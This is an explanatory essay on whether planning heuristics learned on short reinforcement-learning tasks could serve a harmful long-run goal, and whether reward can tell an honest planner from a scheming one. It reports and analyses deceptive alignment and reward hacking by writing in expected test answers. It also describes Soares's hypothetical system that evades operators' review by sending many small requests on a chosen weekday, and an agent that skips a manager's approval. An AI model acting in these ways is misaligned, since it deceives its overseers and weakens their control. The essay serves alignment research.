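# Whether planning heuristics learned on short tasks also serve harmful long-run goals, and whether training can tell the difference

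## What the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to make language models better at programming and other practical work. Many of the tasks are short, since a developer can check a repaired program within the hour but would have to wait years to find out whether a business strategy had worked. A system that gets good at many short tasks probably learns something more general than the answers, perhaps ways of planning, such as splitting a problem into parts or finding a route round an obstacle.

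Some researchers worry that planning heuristics learned on short tasks would work equally well for a system that aimed to take control away from people over a period of years. One reply is that a system without that aim would plan in the same ways and earn the same scores, so training would not favor the dangerous system. But if the scores are the same, training would not penalize the dangerous system either.

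### How scored episodes change a network

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a set of probabilities for what text comes next. When the model works as a coding agent, that text may be a command to open a file or run a program.

Suppose a company's payment program has started charging some customers twice, and a coding agent has one hour to repair it. At the end of the hour, an automatic check runs the program's tests, and the agent scores 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. One complete attempt is an *episode*, and the score that training assigns to it is the *reward*.

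The developer runs the task many times. The attempts differ because the network's outputs are probabilities. If three of eight attempts produce a working repair, the average reward is 3/8, so each successful attempt is 5/8 above the average and each failed one is 3/8 below it. For each weight, a typical training algorithm calculates which small change would make the steps of the successful attempts more probable and the steps of the failed ones less probable. It then changes the weights in proportion to each attempt's distance from the average. A single round strengthens everything in the successful attempts, including idle steps, and the useful steps become more strongly reinforced than the idle ones only over many rounds.

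Reward that arrives at the end of an episode can still teach a system to plan ahead within it. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay sceptical of the danger, give the example of chess, where a system rewarded for winning learns to sacrifice a queen to win the game. But the training calculation uses only the steps and the score, not the aim behind a move, so two agents that took the same steps for different reasons would get the same score.

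### Planners and their rules of thumb

A *planner* is a system that chooses actions by working out which ones lead to an outcome it is aiming at. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use much the same definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and illustrate it with an agent called PlaNet. PlaNet learned one model that estimates the present state of its surroundings, another that predicts the state an action will lead to, and a third that predicts reward. To choose an action, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and refines the sequences before it acts. A language model has no components designated for these jobs. Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far such networks plan implicitly in their weights, but they expect planning to become much more common as systems improve, because it uses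 limited data efficiently.

No planner can examine every possible sequence of actions in a sizable task, so planners need *heuristics*, rules of thumb that reduce the effort of planning or improve its results without guaranteeing the best plan. For example, a driver might always take the road that points most directly toward the destination. This usually helps, but sometimes the road leads to a river with no bridge.

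The payment program would teach several. Suppose that six of its forty tests fail. An agent that treats the six as one mystery may waste the hour, while an agent that runs each failing test alone will find that four concern double charges and two concern refunds, so training strengthens the habit of splitting the problem. The double-charge tests all stop at the same call to a bank's server, and until the agent deals with that call it can get no further with them; it learns to look for what blocks progress. It learns to gather access and information, by reading the error logs and asking for permission to see past transactions. It learns to keep its options open, by saving a copy of the program before altering anything. It also learns to predict what the reviewer will accept, the reviewer here being the automatic check, since a repair that the check rejects earns nothing however sound it is.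 (That last skill could also help an agent to pass the check without mending the program, which is a case of *reward hacking*: earning a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend.)

None of these habits is specific to payments. Gathering access and information is an *instrumental subgoal*, something useful for almost any final goal, as are acquiring resources and staying in operation. On staying in operation, Ngo and colleagues repeat a phrase from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They add that for a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, survival is useful only until the coffee arrives. Similarly, access to the transaction records is useful to an agent whose only goal is to repair the program until the repair is done, while an agent with a goal ten years off could have a use for that access for ten years.

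### The length of a task and the horizon of a goal

A planner's *horizon* is how far ahead its aims reach. It is easy to confuse with the length of the planner's current task, partly because researchers use "horizon" for both. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) uses "long-horizon" to describe tasks that are themselves long, such as a large engineering project or a series of novels full of foreshadowing.

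The length of a task doesn't determine how far ahead the goal behind it reaches. A person who works a one-hour shift to save for a house is doing a short task for a long-run goal. A commenter on Soares's post imagines the opposite case, in which an AI system works on a six-month objective while a human reviewer looks at one hour of its actions at a time and rates how promising they seem. The commenter thinks such a system is far less likely to end up wanting the six-month outcome than wanting to take actions that the reviewer will rate well. Its goal might then extend no further than the next review.

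Barak and Edelman instead call a goal short-term if its product can be judged on its own merits, as software or a bridge design can, and long-term if it calls for a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They conclude that machines built for short-term work "cannot by design have any long-term goals". That conclusion does not follow from the length of the work alone, as the example of the person saving for a house shows. One point of disagreement between the two sides is whether training on short tasks yields short aims.

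*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether AI systems would feign good behaviour during training to gain power later, defines an episode as the span of time over which training actively pressures a system to do well. This span may differ from what a developer would call an episode. If a company lowered an agent's score for an hour-long repair because customers complained a month later, training would be rewarding attention to the whole month.

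### Two planners, one repair

Suppose two agents have learned all the heuristics above. The *honest planner* repairs the payment program because its aim is to do the assigned task. It doesn't hide its aims, so if someone asks why it wanted the transaction records, it gives the real reason. The *harmful planner* has a long-run goal that would take control away from people, such as running the company's computers permanently with nobody able to switch it off. It also repairs the program, because a good score helps it reach that goal.

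Ngo and colleagues give two reasons why a system with an unwanted long-run goal would behave well during training. Supervisors are more likely to trust a system that scores well and to deploy copies of it, and training is less likely to make large changes to the goals of a system that already earns high reward. Behaving as the trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later is known as *deceptive alignment*, and it requires a long planning horizon. Ngo and colleagues reproduce a diagram that illustrates this with a hypothetical comparison of two systems that have the same unwanted goal and differ only in how far ahead they plan. The short-sighted system pursues its goal at once and loses reward, so training alters it until it behaves as intended. The far-sighted system behaves as intended throughout training, so it avoids being altered and pursues its goal afterwards.

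In the payment example, the two planners issue the same commands in the same order, and the tests pass for both. This is an assumption, and a real harmful planner might behave differently. It would have to work out why a good score serves its distant goal and keep checking for chances to act on that goal, and Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning could reduce its performance. He also points out that until a system understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a harmful goal, so training will penalise the goal whenever it leads the system to give up reward. Training could also produce other kinds of agent, and Carlsmith's classification includes systems that care about the reward itself, and only within the episode. Comparing the honest and harmful planners is useful because it isolates one difficulty, which is that an hour of observed good work is compatible with both.

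### Three claims that people run together

The *transfer claim* is that heuristics learned on short tasks would also help in pursuing harmful long-run goals. Anyone trying to take lasting control of a company's computers would have to break the work into stages, identify obstacles, collect passwords and money, avoid irreversible steps, and predict what the staff will tolerate. The payment repair uses the same habits on a smaller scale.

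The *selection claim* is that training on short tasks is more likely to produce a harmful planner than an honest one. It can be false even if the transfer claim is true. A locksmithing course teaches skills that a burglar could use, but it doesn't follow that the course produces more burglars than locksmiths. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the corresponding point about AI in reply to Soares. A system may be good at working out which action would produce the most of some quantity X without wanting X, and it may apply the same procedures to Y when asked about Y. (A planning procedure that takes the goal as an input, and so works for many goals, is called *retargetable search*.) If the system pursues whatever its instructions name, its owner can redirect it by changing them. Christiano observes that arguments about AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to do that.

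The *indifference claim* is that reward cannot separate two planners that behave alike in training, so it pushes towards neither. One way to see what this implies is to treat training as a test that sorts among ready-made candidates, and to apply the ordinary rule for updating odds on evidence:

odds of harmful to honest after training = odds before training × (probability that a harmful planner earns these scores ÷ probability that an honest planner earns them)

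If the two planners behave identically in every episode, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds do not change. If one candidate in a hundred was harmful at the start, one in a hundred will be harmful at the end, however many episodes are run. This is a simplification, because real training changes a single network in small steps, and the path it takes may matter. But it shows why, under the indifference claim, the agent's excellent record of repairs supports neither a pessimist's view that it is harmful nor the company's view that it is honest. The claim also does not imply that the two possibilities are equally likely, since it leaves the starting odds open.

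The indifference claim also allows the selection claim to be true for other reasons. Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a system to perform well as a means to power, whereas the other goals that fit good performance are much more specific. Training might produce a goal from the first, wider group even though reward never preferred it. The indifference claim does rule out the inference from "these heuristics would serve a harmful goal" to "rewarding them produces harmful goals".

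Soares comes closest to treating skill and aims as inseparable. He holds that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for AI systems to succeed at long tasks without coming to want things, in the sense of steering back towards a target whatever gets in the way. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, defends a conditional claim related to the selection claim, that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if companies race ahead, if training on human feedback keeps working at larger scale and if safety efforts stay naive. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that a capable, goal-directed system would be performing well in training in substantial part as a means to power, but his figure is for training on long-horizon tasks, and he suggests shorter ones as a possible way of lowering it. Christiano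 expects a system that earns high reward in many settings to want reward, something that goes along with reward, or something that reward helps it to get. Both planners could fit this description. Barak and Edelman doubt that the transfer claim extends to strategy over years, because they think the world is too chaotic for superior planning at that range to give an AI system a significant advantage over people with short-term AI systems to help them.

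## The case that planning heuristics serve harmful goals as well as useful ones

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a rule of thumb learned in pursuit of one goal will still help when the goal changes. He describes an acquaintance whose job has involved a wide variety of tasks, most of which the man did only once and still did decently. People seem able to take on almost any goal and work out how to reach it. Wentworth infers that they have a general, retargetable search procedure, which turns a description of any of these goals into a plan.

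Such a procedure can't work by listing whole plans and comparing them. Wentworth describes a grocery shopper who has very little free time but several stores to choose from. She first finds a free hour, then picks the store closest to where she will be, and leaves the exact route for later. In effect, she drops most of the requirements, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution to guide her search for a complete plan. Computer scientists call this *relaxing* the problem. Relaxation can generate a heuristic for a goal the planner has never pursued.

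### One rule and two targets

A small maze shows how this works. It has fifteen cells, and a walker can move up, down, left or right.

```
A  B  C  D  E
F  G  H  I | J
K  L  M  N  O
```

The only wall stands between I and J. The walker starts at H and wants to reach the exit at J. Relaxing the problem means ignoring the wall, which puts the exit two steps from H and one from I. For each cell it reaches, the search adds the steps already taken to the wall-free count of steps left, then continues from the cell with the lowest total. It breaks ties by choosing the cell with fewer steps left by that count.

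From H, cell I scores 1 + 1 = 2, while C, G and M each score 1 + 3 = 4, so the search continues from I, where the wall blocks it. The cells above and below I score 2 + 2 = 4. The search tries D, then E (3 + 1 = 4), and reaches J by the shortest route, H–I–D–E–J, after continuing from only four cells. A search that spread evenly in all directions would have continued from at least eleven.

Now suppose the walker wants a key that somebody dropped at K. From H, cells G and M score 1 + 2 = 3, and C and I score 1 + 4 = 5. The search continues from M, then from L (2 + 1 = 3), and reaches K. It has continued from three cells, counting H, while the search that spreads evenly needs at least six. Every number has changed, but the rule is still to ignore the wall and count the steps to the target.

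A walker might instead have learned the habit "always turn towards the exit". When the exit is the target, this habit gives the same first move as the rule, from H to I. But the habit has its goal built in, so when the key is the target it still sends the walker to I, a step further from K. Someone who watched the walker only on trips to the exit could not tell whether it had learned the habit or the rule.

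Whether it helps to choose the paths that seem to point towards the goal depends on the maze. In the hedge maze at Egeskov Castle in Denmark, visitors who keep doing so get trapped in a loop, and they do better by choosing the paths that seem to point away. Wentworth claims more generally that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and rather little on the goal. He gives another example in his talk *Mazes and Duality*. If a barrier with a single gap cuts a maze in two, anyone crossing from one side to the other must go through the gap, so they can plan the journey in two parts, to the gap and from it. Knowing about the gap helps with every journey between the two sides.

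Wentworth explains the pattern by pointing out that an environment has constraints that stay the same whatever anyone is trying to do in it. These include physical laws, human laws, and shortages of time and money. The same few constraints usually hold projects up, so a rule for dealing with them is useful for many projects. The shopper's rule of finding a free hour first would also help her arrange a meeting or a holiday, though it would be less useful to someone with plenty of time. A planner can also store its solutions to common subproblems. Wentworth does not count these as heuristics, since they mostly speed up a search without steering it, but they too are useful for many goals in the same environment.

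The company where the coding agent repaired the payment program is an environment in this sense. By the end of its training, the agent may know how to get access to restricted records, how long the bank's server takes to respond, and which changes nobody can undo. This knowledge would be as useful for stealing from the company as for repairing its software.

However, the argument covers changing the goal within the same environment, and a project to take control away from people might change both. Wentworth himself notes that straight-line distance is an excellent guide for road trips but no help in moderating an online debate. The transfer claim is therefore strongest where the harmful project would involve the same computers, permissions and reviewers as the training tasks. It is weaker where the project would depend on politics or rivalry between states, which an hour-long programming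 task hardly involves.

### Why training might produce a planner of this kind

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to find a general search procedure, provided that the tasks vary enough and the network can represent one. The first is that such a procedure is compact: a few general rules use fewer of the network's weights than a separate rule for each task. The remaining weights can take almost any value without breaking the solution, so many different settings of the network contain it, and training is more likely to find one of them.

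The second reason is that planning breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same type. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and getting to Sacramento is also a route problem, with a different destination. A planner that can change its search target can use one procedure for the whole journey and each part of it. On this view, even a system that only ever has one final goal would benefit from a search that accepts other goals, because it has to pursue a long series of subgoals.

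Chess programs are a reason to doubt that planning heuristics serve all goals equally well. Stockfish, one of the strongest, combines search with highly specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win, and it can draw on tables of solved endgames. If somebody wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still work, but the specialised rules would favour the wrong moves and the tables would be useless. Specialised rules can be much faster than general ones, so training on a narrow range of tasks may well favour them. Those who think planning heuristics are general accept this for narrow systems, but reply that the systems that could threaten human control are the ones that cope with many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and that such systems can't rely so heavily on single-purpose rules. Only experiments on trained networks can settle how far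 planning skill is independent of goals in practice.

Wentworth also sees an opportunity here, because researchers who could find where a network represents the goal of its search could replace that goal with one they had chosen. They would need to change only the outermost goal, since the search must still be able to set subgoals. The proposal can work only if a planner's skill does not depend on its goal, which the transfer claim also requires. That independence would make a planner easier to misuse, but also easier to correct with good enough tools. Researchers would still have to choose a safe goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a system far more capable than people.

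### Errors of skill and errors of aim

Retargetable search explains how a planner could serve a bad goal, but not how it would end up with both strong skills and a bad goal. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares claimed that an AI system's capabilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment, meaning its tendency to aim at what people want. Researchers who share this view give two main arguments for it.

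General ability lowers almost any training *loss*, a measure of error that training reduces, so a low loss corresponds to a high reward. Training is never quite what its designers think it is, because it contains mislabelled examples, bugs and strategies that nobody foresaw. If an engineer means to teach a model to memorise weather records but feeds it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will know less about the weather than the engineer hoped, but it will still know more than it did before. Similarly, an agent that earns reward by fooling its automatic checker gets practice at being clever if the checker is hard to fool.

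Mistakes in training do more damage to a model's aims than to its ability to plan. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, training will reward agreeableness without also making the model more sincere. Some researchers even argue that a system with exactly the intended aims would earn less reward than one without them. Many different tasks teach a system to plan well, but it can learn to want what people want only from signals that refer to those wants, and developers have to build those signals deliberately.

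The other argument is that a capable system tends to correct its own errors of skill but has no similar tendency to correct its values. Suppose that almost every logarithm problem in a model's training data had an answer beginning with the digit 2. The model learns a general method for calculating logarithms, because it needs the remaining digits, but it also learns a strong habit of writing 2 first. Later it has to calculate a logarithm for a program that simulates a suspension bridge. It writes 2 first, the answer is wrong, and the program fails or simulates the bridge badly. The model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring the habit. No trainer has to step in, because the model is trying to get the simulation to work and the wrong digit prevents that.

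A model's values can also be flawed. For example, raters might sometimes reward flattery in training meant to teach kindness, so that the model comes to value seeming kind and making people dependent on it when it can. The model may well notice this, but the flaw won't crash a program, as a planning error might, and the model has only its present values by which to judge its values. If it reconsiders them, it might drop the flattery, but it could equally drop the kindness or merge the two into something its trainers never imagined.

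Humans offer a parallel. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but hinders someone sitting a maths exam, so people who want to pass try to stay calm. Evolution also gave people sexual desire, which led to reproduction before there were condoms but often doesn't now. Few people regard that as a fault they ought to correct.

A model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct its other values. The trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough that it prevailed over the rest. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this dispute, describes optimists as holding that a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can guide a system in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the system has that motivation at all. The review also lists Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*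 (2024), whose title reverses Soares's claim.

The self-correction argument seems sound, but it gives as much reason to expect an honest aim to persist as a wrong one, since the system would judge any proposed change by whichever aim it already had. The argument also applies mainly to errors that the trainers miss, because the system still gets outside correction while they can see and penalise the bad behaviour.

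### A way round a trained aversion

Developers worried about the misuse of general skills might train a system to be averse to it. Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that the system would tend to get around this aversion through general problem-solving. He wrote the essay after talking with researchers at large AI laboratories who seemed to think that simply training a system not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

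His illustration is a system that sends instructions to a laboratory. Training has left it with an aversion to deceiving its operators, so it stops reasoning whenever its thoughts turn toward deception. The operators review unusually long instructions before the laboratory can act on them, which causes delays. The system has a batch of long instructions to send. It routinely checks for things that might go wrong, a habit it was rewarded for in the past, and this time it finds that long instructions are delayed much more than short ones. It extrapolates from the delays and concludes that there is a small but unacceptable chance of bringing the laboratory to a standstill.

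The system can't consider how to avoid the operators' review, because doing so triggers the aversion, but it can treat the delay like any other obstacle. Its reasoning about the delay keeps breaking off, so it treats the interruptions as an obstacle too. It tries a method that has worked on other stubborn problems, which is to restate the problem in an abstract form and solve it there. In the abstract version, the operators are points in a diagram, with numbers for how closely each one checks. The diagram doesn't trigger the aversion, which developed in response to thoughts about deceiving people. The system finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first, which is in effect a plan for avoiding careful review.

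No single step in this sequence is deceptive. Checking for problems, removing obstacles and looking at a difficulty from another angle are habits that the payment repair would have strengthened. Soares argues that this makes the problem hard to train away. Developers can add an aversion to open deception with hardly any effect on the system's performance, but an aversion to combining useful methods in new ways would cripple it. Deceiving the operators really would help the system finish its work, he argues, and a good general problem-solver is good at discovering such facts. He concludes that developers would have to change something other than a deceptive quality in the system's thoughts.

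The system in the story is trying to finish a batch of experiments and has no long-run goal. The example therefore suggests that a system could use general heuristics to defeat a safeguard while pursuing a short-term goal its developers had set, which is in one way more worrying than the transfer claim. It doesn't explain how a system would acquire the goal of taking control from people.

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely in its details. He claims that any system capable of such work must organise its reasoning somehow, and that its methods will combine in ways its developers did not intend. The story shows how this could happen but not how often. Mark Xu, of the research organisation ARC, commented on a draft and wondered why the system would resort to an abstract diagram when there might be much more mundane ways round the aversion. Soares agreed this was a fair question. Xu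 also thought that most people who hope to make AI systems honest plan to go beyond penalising visible deception and train them to report their own reasoning faithfully. Soares answered that such training would run into a similar difficulty, because a system can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it.

Soares sees two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build a system whose goals deception would never advance, so that however hard it considered the question, it would conclude that it should not deceive. Or they could make sure that its methods never combine to produce deception. Soares thinks the second is possible in principle but requires a far deeper understanding of the system's reasoning than people expect to need. He adds that success with early systems would be weak evidence about later ones, since a less capable system has fewer indirect ways to reach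 the same result. He may be right, but this also means that reassuring results from present systems could not count for much against his view.

### The question that research requires

While drafting that essay, Soares also responded to a draft by Holden Karnofsky. The response, published as *Truth and Advantage*, led to a long exchange, which Karnofsky summarised in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). They agree that a powerful system is dangerous if it pursues instrumental subgoals, such as gaining control of resources, and does not reliably avoid actions that are pretty obviously unintended or dangerous. They also agree that rewarding systems for ever more ambitious results would probably produce such systems, because they would learn to avoid dangerous actions only where their overseers could catch them.

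They disagree about gentler training, and Karnofsky proposed a deliberately simple case to show how. Developers train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to predict text until it can do first-rate research on AI alignment. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. Both men think that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. If this procedure had a 20 per cent or greater chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that developers might simply get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance were 10 per cent or less, he would think that safety needed large advances in technique.

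Soares expects the imitation to fail because of what Alice does when she runs out of instructions. Suppose she has worked out what each part of a neural network does, and must now decide without a plan what to do with these observations. A model that had learned only her surface behaviour might analyse the first part again, or write at length without getting anywhere. Soares argues that to do what Alice would do, the model needs habits such as asking what the larger purpose is, building general understanding and removing obstacles. These are instrumental subgoals, and the model will have practised them often because people constantly pursue them in the text it learned from.

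He thinks Alice's restraint is much harder to learn. Most of her good behaviour is what a person with almost any goal would do in her position. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve her goal. A model could therefore predict her behaviour correctly without learning what restrains her. This resembles the problem with the two planners and the payment program, except that here the model learns from examples rather than reward.

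In a comment on the discussion, Wentworth describes the habit he thinks Soares has in mind. After spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical result, he became convinced it was false. He then had to ask why he had wanted the result and how else he could get what he wanted from it, perhaps from a more general result with a weaker version of the same useful properties. Designers and engineers do something similar when a promising type of design doesn't work. The habit matters whenever nobody starts with a correct plan, so research depends on it.

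Asking "Why did I want this, and how else can I get it?" can also loosen a constraint. Wentworth imagines developers asking an AI system to work out how to make AI corrigible, which roughly means willing to let people correct it and switch it off. In this scenario, corrigibility as they first defined it turns out to be impossible. A system that then asks the same question will tend to look for loopholes. If its real goal only roughly matches what the developers intended, the loopholes are likely to lie exactly where the two differ. Something similar could happen to the payment agent. Suppose it has learned to ask for a manager's approval before it changes live records, and the manager is away. If it wanted approval so that the repair would count as finished, the question may lead it to finish the repair without approval. If it wanted approval because the manager ought to decide, the question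 would lead it to wait or find another manager.

Karnofsky replies that avoiding obviously dangerous actions is a much lower standard than capturing human values. A system doesn't need a correct theory of the good life to avoid egregiously awful actions, and a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach it to avoid them. He also argues that useful research may need far less reflection than Soares supposes. He can imagine a system that is unimpressive in many ways, and hardly ever reconsiders its aims, doing alignment research of almost any quality. He suspects that this second disagreement is more important, because if research did require deep reflection, he would find it much less plausible that a system would keep avoiding dangerous actions.

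The first reply has some merit. Language models learn from a great deal of text about what people find shocking, so a system with the goal of avoiding shocking actions could regularly summarise its plans and have a second model judge whether most people would object. But this helps only if the system already has that goal. The people in the training text have also very rarely been in a position to seize great power, so their everyday restraint is weak evidence of what a model imitating them would do in that position.

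Soares put his confidence in his argument at around 85 per cent. Karnofsky could imagine somebody who had thought it through in much more detail reaching 70 per cent, but he had not got that far himself. Much of Soares's confidence comes from a game he plays against himself. One side describes a way for the system to go wrong after training, the other names a training example that would have prevented it, and they continue until one has to resort to something far-fetched. He concedes that he and Karnofsky would each expect to win, and that it is hard to agree on what counts as far-fetched, so the game can't do much to persuade anyone else.

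Karnofsky proposed observations that should change his mind or Soares's. Soares should reconsider if AI systems trained with roughly 2023 methods did original alignment work as good as a respectable published paper while showing little sign of reflecting on their aims. Karnofsky would reconsider if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal because he thinks much of what people count as alignment progress is worthless.

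Wentworth agrees with Soares that Karnofsky's training procedure would probably fail, since it could go wrong in several independent ways, but he puts much less weight on this one than Soares does. He says Soares sees the slow part of intellectual progress as noticing that an idea is wrong and letting go of it. Wentworth thinks the slow part is finding a useful and correct idea among exponentially many possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts of an old theory is fairly quick after that. If he is right, research would still teach a system to question its subgoals, but the system could do a good deal of research without relying so heavily on that habit.

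Even on Soares's account, not all the habits that research needs are dangerous. Gaining general knowledge and preventing people from switching the system off are both instrumental subgoals. But a system could be excellent at gaining knowledge and not tend to resist being switched off, unless it also had a goal that it couldn't achieve once switched off.

### Ability and motive

These arguments make a good case that heuristics learned on short tasks would add to a harmful planner's *ability*, at least in environments like those where it learned them. General search can be used for new goals, an environment constrains everyone acting in it in much the same way, and a capable system fills the gaps in its own skills.

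These arguments leave the planner's motive open. The rule for the maze led the walker to the exit and to the key equally well, and nobody could tell from the rule which one the walker would head for. *Deep Deceptiveness* and the discussion with Karnofsky come closer to supplying a motive, because in both, ordinary problem-solving weakens a restraint. But the system in each case already has a goal that the restraint obstructs, and in the laboratory story that goal is to finish a batch of experiments. A harmful planner needs a goal that extends years ahead and puts the planner in conflict with the people in charge of it, and none of these arguments shows that training on hour-long tasks would produce such a goal.

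## The case that reward does not favour a harmful planner over an honest one

An honest planner needs the same heuristics as a harmful one to do the same work, so the usefulness of those heuristics is no reason to expect one planner rather than the other. This is the indifference claim's answer to the selection claim, and a small calculation shows what that answer depends on.

### A slope of zero

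Suppose an agent with the heuristics averages 0.8 over many tasks like the payment repair, and an agent without them averages 0.5. The score depends on whether the agent has the heuristics, but not on why it is doing the work.

| | With the heuristics | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest planner | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmful planner | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Part of the selection claim's appeal comes from comparing a harmful planner that has the heuristics with an honest planner that lacks them. The harmful planner scores 0.3 higher, but the heuristics account for the whole difference.

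Let h be the share of attempts in which the agent uses the heuristics. Its expected reward is 0.8h + 0.5(1 − h), which equals 0.5 + 0.3h. This rises with h, so training increases h. Now suppose the agent always uses the heuristics, and let q be the weight on the harmful planner, meaning the share of attempts in which the harmful aim directs the work. Then

expected reward = 0.8q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8

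The q cancels out, so expected reward is the same for every value of q. Training to increase expected reward therefore puts no pressure on q in either direction.

According to *Physics of RL*, a post on how patterns of reasoning spread during training, a pattern becomes more common if it correlates with high reward. Attempts that use the heuristics average a reward of 0.8 and attempts that don't average 0.5, so the heuristics spread. If the agent uses them in half its attempts, whatever its aim, then attempts directed by the harmful aim and attempts directed by the honest one both average 0.65, so reward favours neither aim.

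If the planners take every step with the same probability, no single attempt can change q, because changing q makes no step more or less probable. But q can change if the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts and the training algorithm treats that text as part of the attempt. A lucky run of successes after harmful reasoning would then raise q, and an unlucky run of failures would lower it. Over many rounds q might move far from where it started, but the reward would not push it up or down on average.

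### What the calculation assumes

The two planners must behave identically on every input they meet in training, including the unusual ones. Suppose an error log in one task contains an administrator's password. The honest planner reports it and carries on. The harmful planner must do the same, perhaps because it suspects a trap or expects a better opportunity later. If it sometimes took the password and the trainers penalised it for doing so, its expected reward would fall below 0.8 and training would push q down.

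For the two planners to behave identically, honest work must also earn the highest score on their tasks. If an agent can pass the automatic check by writing in the expected answers, a harmful planner that needs a good score may cheat and outscore the honest planner, which won't.

The planners must also cost the same to run, so the harmful planner's extra reasoning about its distant goal must not lower its score.

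Finally, the argument assumes that only reward influences the outcome. This rules out examining the network's internal workings. It also rules out *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training settle on one solution rather than another that scores equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the example of a network that learns to separate two classes of objects differing in both colour and shape. When the colours are swapped, the network sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have worked just as well in training. Inductive bias might favour either the harmful planner or the honest one.

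The calculation also assumes that both planners use the heuristics equally often. Suppose instead that early in training the harmful planner uses them in 60 per cent of its attempts and the honest planner in 40 per cent. Their average rewards are then 0.68 and 0.62, so training raises q, even though the harmful aim adds nothing to the score. The advantage disappears once both planners always use the heuristics, but q has already risen by then. The selection claim could therefore be true if good planning habits tended to arrive together with harmful aims. Its defenders would have to show that they do, because showing that the habits are useful isn't enough.

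A real network has no single weight that corresponds to q. Its aims and its planning skills may share weights, in which case strengthening the skills would also change the aims. The calculation shows that reward favours neither aim, but it does not show that training leaves the aims unchanged.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

Honest and harmful planners are not the only systems that could tie. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting what will motivate AI systems, starts by asking which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that help those same patterns survive into *deployment*, when people put the trained system to use. Three of its answers are:

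- *fitness-seekers*, which want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake
- *schemers*, which want influence in deployment because it would help them reach some long-term goal
- *kludges*, which have a collection of narrower aims that happen to produce high scores on the training tasks, such as pleasing the user or making particular tests pass.

The harmful planner is a schemer. If only one way of behaving is best in training, all three behave that way, and an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell them apart.

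Agents that act alike in training for different reasons may act very differently afterwards. Suppose an agent passes a programming test by writing in the expected answers. If it did this because it wants reward, a more capable agent with the same motive might find entirely new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. If it did this out of a narrow habit that worked on the training tasks, it is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. A schemer that cheated in order to be deployed might then start trying to disable oversight.

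The honest planner does not fit neatly into this list, because all three kinds of system on it would cheat whenever cheating scored higher. The honest planner earns as much reward as they do only on tasks where honest work scores best. The model also leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which the post suggests could influence those aims more than anything else. A system might leave training with one aim and reason its way to another, and we could not predict the new aim from the equal reward in training.

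### One behaviour and many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related theorem about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They considered how a machine could work out what a person wants by watching what the person does. Because people plan imperfectly, the machine has to infer both the person's goal and the procedure, biases included, that the person uses to turn that goal into actions.

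Armstrong and Mindermann represent a goal as a function R that gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. They call R a reward function, but it describes what the person wants, not a trainer's score. A planning procedure p takes a goal and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from watching the person.

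Even then, every possible goal R fits, because some procedure ignores R and always produces π. Less trivially, opposite goals can lead to the same action. Suppose the payment agent can either mend the program or delete it, and R assigns a value of 1 to mending and −1 to deleting. A perfect planner picks the action with the higher value, so it mends the program. If the values are reversed, a perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the action with the lower value, also mends the program.

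The same construction works for any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed procedure −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so applying −p to −R gives p(R) = π. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation of behaviour could separate them.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the perverse planner, even though that planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two reversals to a program for (p, R) produces a program for (−p, −R), so in any reasonable programming language the two lengths are nearly the same.

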